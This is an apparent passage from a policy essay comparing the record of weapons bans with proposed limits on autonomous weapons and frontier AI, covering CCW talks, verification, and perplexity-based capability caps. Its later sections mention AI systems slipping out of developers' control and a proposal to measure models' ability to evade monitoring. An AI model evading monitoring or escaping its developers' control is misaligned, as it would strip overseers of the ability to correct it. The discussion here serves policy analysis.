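The large difference between the first two rows fits both the utility view and the view that success depends on workable rules. The appendix describes only three rules as regulating a weapon's use rather than banning it: the submarine rules, the 1980 rules on mines, and those on incendiary weapons. All three were meant to protect civilians, and none was a clear success.

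The successes in the last row include treaties that keep weapons off the moon and out of Antarctica. Scharre and Lamberth note that bans on extending warfare to new places succeeded only where deploying weapons there had little military value and the line between what was allowed and what was banned was clear. These cases support the utility view, but they are little evidence of how states behave when a ban would require them to give up a military advantage.

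The 44 attempts are also not independent. Five of the 11 in the first row concern poison or gas, including the treaties of 1925 and 1993, and later treaties often built on earlier ones.

### Four more weapons

Biological weapons, cluster munitions, incendiary weapons and nuclear arms limits extend the comparison.

| Weapon and rule | Value when governments made the rule | Record | Standing in 2026 |
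|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low for most: slow to act and hard to control | Mostly kept, with a huge Soviet violation | In force, without standing international inspections |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Disputed: useful against scattered troops and vehicles | Members destroyed stocks; Russia and Ukraine, both non-members, have used them | In force; Lithuania left in March 2025 |
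| Incendiary weapons, 1980 | High: can reach people in bunkers | Mixed: armies still use them | In force |
| American and Soviet or Russian nuclear limits, from 1972 | High: no substitute has the same effect | Largely kept for decades, but some treaties collapsed | New START reached the end of its term in February 2026 |

The biological weapons ban seems to give the utility view mixed support. The United States had given up these weapons in 1969, before the treaty, but the Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its programme, so at least one government valued the weapon much more than others did. Inspection would be difficult because, as War on the Rocks points out, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent. Negotiations on verification also failed because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

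Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. Lithuania was the first country to leave the treaty banning them. Its reason, as with the mine ban, was the threat from Russia. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, warns of new risks that states will buy cluster munitions and that the weapons will spread.

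Nuclear limits are harder for the utility view to explain. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, credits agreements between the two largest nuclear powers with helping to limit the growth of their arsenals. The utility view can plausibly explain these caps, because the treaties left each side enough warheads to destroy the other, so an extra one had little value. But that reasoning doesn't extend to bans such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which forbids most of its members to have any nuclear weapons and which very few have broken.

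Adding these four cases to the original seven does not settle whether low military value predicts success. If cluster munitions count as low value, the nuclear limits as a success, and the rules on incendiaries, mines and naval tonnage as failures, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 1 time in 15. If cluster munitions instead count as high value and the naval tonnage rules as a success, the figure rises to about 1 in 3.

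### Governments rarely try to ban what they prize

Even a strong pattern might mislead, because governments choose which weapons to negotiate about. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, rejects the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. If it is right, there should be few agreements on such weapons. Arms control agreements are uncommon in general. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states.

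Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, found more direct evidence of this selection. Among 109 states eligible to join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, those involved in military conflicts, or with the resources for a nuclear programme, were less likely to ratify.

Selection can distort the comparison in two directions. A ban on a weapon of little military value may seem to work even though armies would have ignored the weapon anyway, which exaggerates how much low value helps. But if governments negotiate limits on a militarily valuable weapon only when they expect the deal to be enforceable, as Fearon's argument implies, those limits will succeed more often than a typical limit on such a weapon would, and high value will look less harmful than it is. Signed treaties alone are not enough to determine which distortion is larger.

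Arms control agreements may be rare for reasons other than the military value of the weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this rarity to a conflict between transparency and security. An inspector who checks a base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. A state may therefore reject inspections thorough enough to satisfy its rival, even if both would save money by disarming.

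In their model, one state is tempted to arm in secret while another watches. Without inspections, a deal can last only if:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and *τ* is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the total benefit of the deal to both states, *G* is what the cheater gains by becoming armed instead of being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. *δ* is the value of the next period relative to the present one. The left side is the most that the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

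With invented values of *δ* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.2, *S* = 1, *k* = 0.2 and *G* = 3, the deal can last if the other state detects at least 22 per cent of these attempts. If *G* rises to 5 and the other values stay the same, the required share rises to 72 per cent. A more valuable weapon makes a deal harder to keep, but good enough detection can compensate.

This argument would explain why limits on battleships succeeded between the wars while wider arms limits did not. Spies could monitor battleship construction, so no government had to admit inspectors. Broader limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted for fear of revealing its weaknesses and France insisted on because it feared Germany.

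### Measuring value before the result is known

A ban can also reduce a weapon's military value, because armies stop improving the weapon, as may have happened with gas. An assessment made twenty years into a successful ban is therefore poor evidence of why the ban succeeded, so the assessment needs to predate the ban.

Judging a weapon's value at the time of signing avoids hindsight, but early assessments are often wrong, as they were for submarines in 1899 and for bombing in 1937.

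Random errors in rating weapons' military value usually make a real relationship between low value and a ban's success look weaker. Historians who know which bans failed are likely to make it look stronger, because they tend to look for reasons why those weapons were useful. Both kinds of error probably affect the seven cases. Giving several military historians the documents from before each rule, with later events removed, and comparing their ratings would partly address this, though well-known cases would still be hard to disguise.

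### What larger studies have found

Statistical studies of arms control cover more agreements, but few measure the military value of the forbidden weapon. Lippert's *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (2024) compares 22 agreements between rivals since the First World War, excluding humanitarian bans. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that tend to produce the same result.

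Agreements tended to fail when they limited the national arsenals of rival great powers, or when such powers took part without an outside body to carry out the agreement. The first result is roughly what the utility view predicts, since great powers value their main forces highly, but rivalry and distrust could also explain it.

Lippert's scores depend heavily on how he defines success. On a scale from 0 to 1, he gave the Washington Naval Treaty 0.4 and the London naval treaties 0, partly because members later fought each other. He also gave 0 to an Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, although he says that Germany respected it during the short time it was in force. All of these treaties would score higher if success meant restraining warship building rather than keeping the peace.

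There is more statistical research on the NPT than on most treaties. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 6 of 13 studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the other 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship. The main difficulty is that countries with no interest in nuclear weapons can join without giving up much, and their restraint then looks like an effect of the treaty.

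Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by comparing members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate, but warns that governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the two groups may still have differed. If the treaty caused most of the gap, then a treaty can restrain states from acquiring even the most valuable weapon, at least in peacetime and with inspectors and powerful states to enforce it.

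Research on treaties in general is less encouraging. Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work* drew on 224 studies and found measurable progress only for treaties on trade and finance, not for those on security or humanitarian matters. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve results. These findings weaken the case for assuming that weapons bans work, though an average across so many treaties does not show that every ban fails.

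Some of these differences may come from grouping unlike agreements together. *Arms control agreements*, a thesis on treaties made between 1816 and 1987, found that humanitarian rules for war and limits on armaments were associated with different patterns of military spending and conflict. This is another reason to be careful about putting the naval treaties in the same table as the ban on expanding bullets.

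### What evidence would separate the rival views?

A better test would follow each weapon and each government year by year. It would include signed treaties, failed proposals, and weapons that nobody tried to ban. It could start from the dataset in Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, which covers all arms control agreements proposed since 1945.

Researchers would need separate yearly measures of four things: what the weapon offered beyond the best lawful substitute, whether the enemy could detect and respond to its use, how strongly the public and officials condemned it, and whether the armed service had included it in its plans. Budgets, exercises and staff papers could show how much armies valued a weapon before anyone knew whether the ban would hold. Neither Morrow's data nor Legro's eight cases cover all four measures.

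The most informative comparisons would be between cases that differ mainly in one of these conditions. For example, one army might face two enemies, only one of which can retaliate, or an invention might make a weapon more useful while public opinion and the danger of retaliation stay the same.

Such a test would also need many more cases. If 80 per cent of bans on low-value weapons lasted but only 40 per cent of bans on high-value weapons did, researchers would need at least 20 independent bans of each kind to have a good chance of detecting even such a large difference. History may not contain 20 independent bans on weapons that governments valued highly, so detailed studies of a few decisions will probably remain the best evidence.

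## What the record implies for artificial intelligence

Governments and companies are discussing limits on two different kinds of artificial intelligence, and a government could want one limit and reject the other. A ban on autonomous weapons, which once activated select and attack targets without further human action, would govern how armies fight, as the rules on mines and submarines do. The most capable AI systems are general-purpose models that write software, do research and can help people break into computer networks. A limit on these would govern what developers may build in peacetime, so among the seven cases it most resembles the cap on battleships.

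### What autonomy adds to a drone in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine have a pilot, who watches a video feed and steers by radio. Jamming, hills or buildings can cut the link as the drone descends. Some drones therefore carry guidance software for the last stretch. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone flies at it even if the signal fails. Because a person has chosen the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

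Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so a unit could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Her evidence came largely from Ukrainians who make or use the drones, and makers have a reason to quote high figures. But even half that improvement would matter to an army that uses millions of drones.

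The gain is smaller when measured against the best lawful substitute. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but the pilot keeps control until impact.

A drone that chose its own target would also reduce the number of pilots needed. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times to coordinate small groups of drones, usually three. Three people could run a mission that would otherwise have needed nine, though they still decided whether to attack.

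Most of the measured advantage therefore comes from software that completes an attack on a target a person has picked. There is much less evidence about weapons that pick their own targets. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Nicole van Rooijen, head of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, as saying in November 2026 that armies are deploying autonomous technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". But that phrase also covers software that only suggests targets to an officer.

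A ban on machines choosing whom to attack would probably weaken armies less today than a ban on guidance software. The military disadvantage will grow if jamming improves or pilots become scarcer. Drones that choose their own targets can also use the same camera and processor as drones that only steer themselves to a target a person has chosen. An army could therefore switch from the permitted version to the forbidden one with a software update, and an enemy who recovered the wreck might not be able to tell which it was.

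### What the Geneva conference agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any member can block a decision. In 2023 members told a group of experts to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a document from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that 128 countries agreed to the text and that it defines the weapons. Løvold calls the report heavily watered down.

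Support for going further was growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Midway through the November review conference, it counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement, according to the legal news site Jurist. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort.

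The conference opened on Monday 16 November, when Russia blocked the agenda, and ended early the following Saturday. Løvold describes how the proposal shrank.

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028; a dozen states wanted it within a year |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
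| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. At the start of the week, 2028 was a deadline for a treaty. Instead, the experts will meet in 2027 and 2028, their drafting mandate will run out in 2028, and members will decide afterwards whether the text becomes a binding protocol.

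Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. There has been a little progress, since the experts may now draft a whole instrument rather than only elements of one. But Russia and the United States can each still stop it from becoming law.

This division fits Royse's argument. The countries leading the campaign are unlikely to fight a large drone war, while Russia is fighting one and the United States is preparing for one. Pakistan also pressed the conference for a decision, although it has never joined the mine ban. It may expect India, which has a larger technology industry, to gain more from autonomous weapons than Pakistan would.

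Supporters could write a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as the opponents of mines did in 1997. In November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, where no state has a veto. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against. Such a treaty could be clear and strict, but at first it would mainly bind states with no plans to use these weapons.

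### Is the blinding-laser ban a precedent?

Campaigners often cite the laser protocol as proof that governments can ban a weapon before armies depend on it. Human Rights Watch made this case in its 2015 memorandum *Precedent for Preemption*, arguing that governments had acted because the weapon offended the public conscience, and that a machine that decides to kill offends it more. The group also argued that the protocol had left other military lasers alone, so a treaty on autonomous weapons need not stop armies from using AI for other purposes.

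Crootof replied that the protocol is a poor precedent. Unlike blinding lasers, autonomous weapons are likely to do some tasks better than anything else. When she wrote in 2015, armies were already using some highly autonomous weapons, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. Governments also disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was, whereas a laser designed to blind is fairly easy to describe. Autonomy is a way of controlling a weapon, so it causes no distinctive wound that doctors could photograph.

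Events since then have mostly strengthened her argument. The Pentagon had ordered only 50 blinding lasers when it cancelled the programme. In July 2025 the American company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits for attack drones under a Pentagon contract. The kits give soldiers most of the equipment required for an autonomous weapon, though they are not necessarily autonomous weapons themselves.

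Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument about drafting. A rule against machines selecting human targets could leave the underlying technology lawful, as the protocol did. States would find such a treaty easier to sign, but they would be no more likely to comply with it once their armies badly wanted the weapon.

### Rules that would cost armies less

The utility view suggests prohibiting uses of autonomy that armies can do without. The most promising candidate is the decision to launch nuclear weapons. An automatic system could guarantee retaliation even if an attack had killed a country's leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for roughly this purpose, though by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker. But a country whose missile submarines would survive an attack gains little from removing people from the decision, and a false alarm could then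 start a nuclear war that destroys it.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Neither leader explained how to verify compliance, and a rival cannot tell from satellite images whether software or an officer gives the final order. But a state that breaks the rule gains so little that weak verification may be enough.

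The most recent American and Chinese statements are broader and less clear. In an interview after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

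A drone that picked its own target would break the rule under the broader wording but might not under the narrower one, because one drone strike is hardly a major operation. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which fits either wording. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work, and Voice of America found it in no written statement released after the talks. An officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute is also "involved", so the two governments could keep the promise even if human judgement largely disappeared.

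In a 2022 working paper, China proposed another ban that would restrain almost nothing states were planning to do. It would cover "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which the paper defined by a set of features that included killing indiscriminately and being impossible to switch off. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so states could probably keep the ban for generations.

In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre considered a more ambitious option, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people rather than vehicles or equipment. At the time, it seemed that armies would give up fairly little military advantage under such a ban, since tanks, ships and radars seemed the most valuable targets for autonomous weapons. Armies in Ukraine now use small drones to attack individual soldiers, so the same ban would require them to give up more. Armies could lose interest in it even if its wording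 stayed the same, as some did with the mine ban.

### How governments value the most capable AI

American officials describe the most capable AI systems as a source of national power. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. On 29 September 2026 he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Bessent said in November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

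China uses similar language. Its 2017 development plan called AI a strategic technology and aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Officials who want money or fewer regulations have reason to exaggerate AI's importance, so their decisions are better evidence than their statements. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, which costs American companies revenue, and the Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. A government would be unlikely to do this for a technology it considered marginal.

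The Trump administration has been willing to discuss AI safety with China, within limits. In May 2026 the two countries agreed to set up shared guardrails for advanced models, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026). The technology news site The Next Web judged Trump's account of those talks to be more a procedural signal than a policy. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down closer cooperation.

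At home, the White House has relied on companies' promises. Technology executives signed a voluntary accord in September that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

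### Why a decisive lead would be hard to restrain

If these governments are right about AI's value, the weapons record looks discouraging. In the earlier model of restraint, a threat of retaliation cannot protect a ban if the first breach wins the war. An AI system might give its owner a decisive advantage of this kind, for example by disabling a rival's networks or by speeding up weapons research until the rival could not catch up. The owner would then have no reason to fear retaliation in kind, and each government would have a reason to build such a system first.

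Building an equal system after a rival breaks a cap would not be enough either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state breaking the cap needs 12 months to turn its lead into a decisive advantage. If its rival notices after three months and needs another 12 to build an equal system, it finishes three months too late. Navies in 1922 did not have this problem, because one extra battleship could not win a war before rival navies had finished theirs.

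A rival could instead stop the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage an opponent's attempt to dominate through AI, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing data centres, and that the prospect of sabotage would deter such attempts. In the example, a rival that noticed after three months would have nine months to act. This restores the threat of retaliation, which would now come before the project succeeded. But the rival would have to recognise a dangerous project from outside and risk a war on that judgement.

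The pessimistic argument also depends on AI being decisive, and governments have a poor record of predicting what will win wars, as Holtzendorff's forecast for submarines and the British forecasts for bombing showed. No one has tested the most capable AI systems in a war between great powers. AI has clearly become very capable, and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have begun resolving open problems in mathematics. But this does not show that AI could disarm a country with nuclear submarines.

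This is a good reason to doubt that the first mover would win, but a weaker reason to expect restraint. Holtzendorff was wrong, but Germany still broke its promise because its leaders believed him.

### What is a system worth if its builder cannot control it?

A weapon that may turn on its owner is less useful, and some of the people building the most capable AI systems say they are not sure they can control them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in November 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative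 to people.

An example with invented numbers shows when the danger of losing control would make a cap possible. A state with a controlled lead gains 20, and its rival loses 20. If anyone loses control, both states lose 100. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and the chance of losing control is the same as if only one built.

| Chance of losing control | Rival's choice | Result of holding back | Result of building |
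|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Holds back | 0 | +8 |
| 10% | Builds | −28 | −10 |
| 30% | Holds back | 0 | −16 |
| 30% | Builds | −44 | −30 |

A state's best strategy changes when the chance of disaster passes one in six. At 10 per cent, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a state would keep to a cap only under some threat or penalty. At 30 per cent, each state does best to copy the other, and mutual restraint can last if each trusts the other to keep to it.

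Fear of losing control is therefore a much stronger reason for an agreement than for stopping alone. That fear helps only if both governments share it, because a state that puts the risk at 10 per cent will want to build even if its rival puts it at 30. A race would probably make developers more careless, and if that raised the risk from 30 to 50 per cent, building would score −50 and holding back would be better even against a rival that went ahead.

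The weapons record only modestly supports this argument. Gas and mines sometimes harmed the armies that used them, but armies kept using both. Those accidents were local, though, and commanders could learn from them.

### Tonnage and perplexity

Rivals capped the battleships they prized by the ton, a measure every navy understood. OpenAI proposed a measure for AI in November 2026, when Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. These limits would be promises by companies, not a weapons prohibition in the sense used so far, but governments could later adopt the same measurements.

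Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of its education, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a word from those before it. Developers then test it on text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the fragment that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* fragments:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), with *n* = *N*

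perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. The Rupture Brief reports that loss on OpenAI's own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and that models began resolving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Using natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

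A cap on perplexity has some of the advantages of a cap on tonnage. It is a single number, and it tracks capability more closely than a chip count would, because developers keep getting more from the same hardware. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed perplexity as one useful metric among several but noted that it covers only pretraining.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, raised the same objection in more detail. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss does not reflect gains from later training, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test a model, and a cap would push them towards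 reinforcement learning, a later stage in which they reward a model for outputs that score well. Kaplan thinks relying more heavily on that stage could be more dangerous.

The figures that Anthropic released bear out the first complaint. They compare loss with the company's internal index of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
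| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Developers under such a cap would probably turn to other methods, as navies turned to cruisers in the 1920s. A cap can still slow a race without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that openly available models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. On that estimate, two years under a cap would yield about as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies, which would put far more into other methods if a cap closed off pretraining.

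Measurement is a bigger problem for perplexity than it was for tonnage. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI is not equivalent to a loss of 0.80 at Anthropic, and outsiders can compare only the trends. Small errors also matter more. Italy's heavy cruisers exceeded their limit by more than 10 per cent without causing the treaty to collapse, but a 10 per cent error at a loss of 0.76 would equal a third of the gap between GPT-3.5 and the models that resolve open problems in mathematics.

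It would help if an outside body held shared test material, and Kaplan raises the idea in his post of placing evaluators inside companies. He also wants to measure general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to manipulate than one. But inspectors who could check them would learn a lot about how a company builds its models. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. Pachocki acknowledged that even publishing the loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

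The biggest difference is that countries would give up more under a cap on AI. Three navies that all built fewer battleships gave up very little. But AI systems also help to find medicines, write software and make money, and a country that accepted a cap would lose some of those benefits even if every rival complied. The comparison with chemical weapons is more encouraging, because governments banned the weapons without closing the chemical industry. They could do this because they were banning particular products, whereas a limit on general capability would apply to useful and dangerous systems alike.

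### What each view predicts

The rival explanations of the weapons record lead to different expectations, and some of them could fail within a few years.

| Explanation | Autonomous weapons | The most capable AI systems | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | States accept bans only on versions they do not want, and looser rules erode as autonomy becomes more useful | Leading states refuse caps or leave them while they expect a large advantage | An army at war forgoes a large, proven advantage from autonomous targeting; a leading state keeps a cap when it could safely pull ahead |
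| Stigma | Armies avoid letting machines choose human targets, or deny doing it, even where it works | Caps last once the public regards building an uncontrollable system as shameful | States that condemned such attacks adopt them openly and meet little protest |
| Military culture | Services built around pilots adopt autonomy slowly, and new drone forces adopt it fast | Few predictions, since companies build the systems | Services with opposite traditions adopt it equally fast under similar conditions |
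| Retaliation and workable rules | Clear limits, such as a human decision on nuclear launch, outlast rules about hidden software | Caps last if rivals can detect a breach and answer before it pays | A vague rule that nobody can check survives a war between well-matched enemies |

The Geneva talks will be an early test of the utility view. On this view, Russia and the United States will accept a binding text in 2028 only if it permits the functions their armies use. If they agreed to give up autonomous attacks on people while such attacks were proving useful in Ukraine, that would cast serious doubt on the view. The harder test would be whether they kept the agreement when one of them went to war.

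AI companies' actions will be harder to interpret. OpenAI's leaders say they paused training and evaluation of their top models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". A company that stops because it fears its own system is not giving up something it values highly, because the danger makes the system less valuable to it. If a company or government was confident it could control its next model and still held off until its rivals agreed on a limit, that would be much stronger evidence that restraint can last even when abandoning it would bring an advantage.
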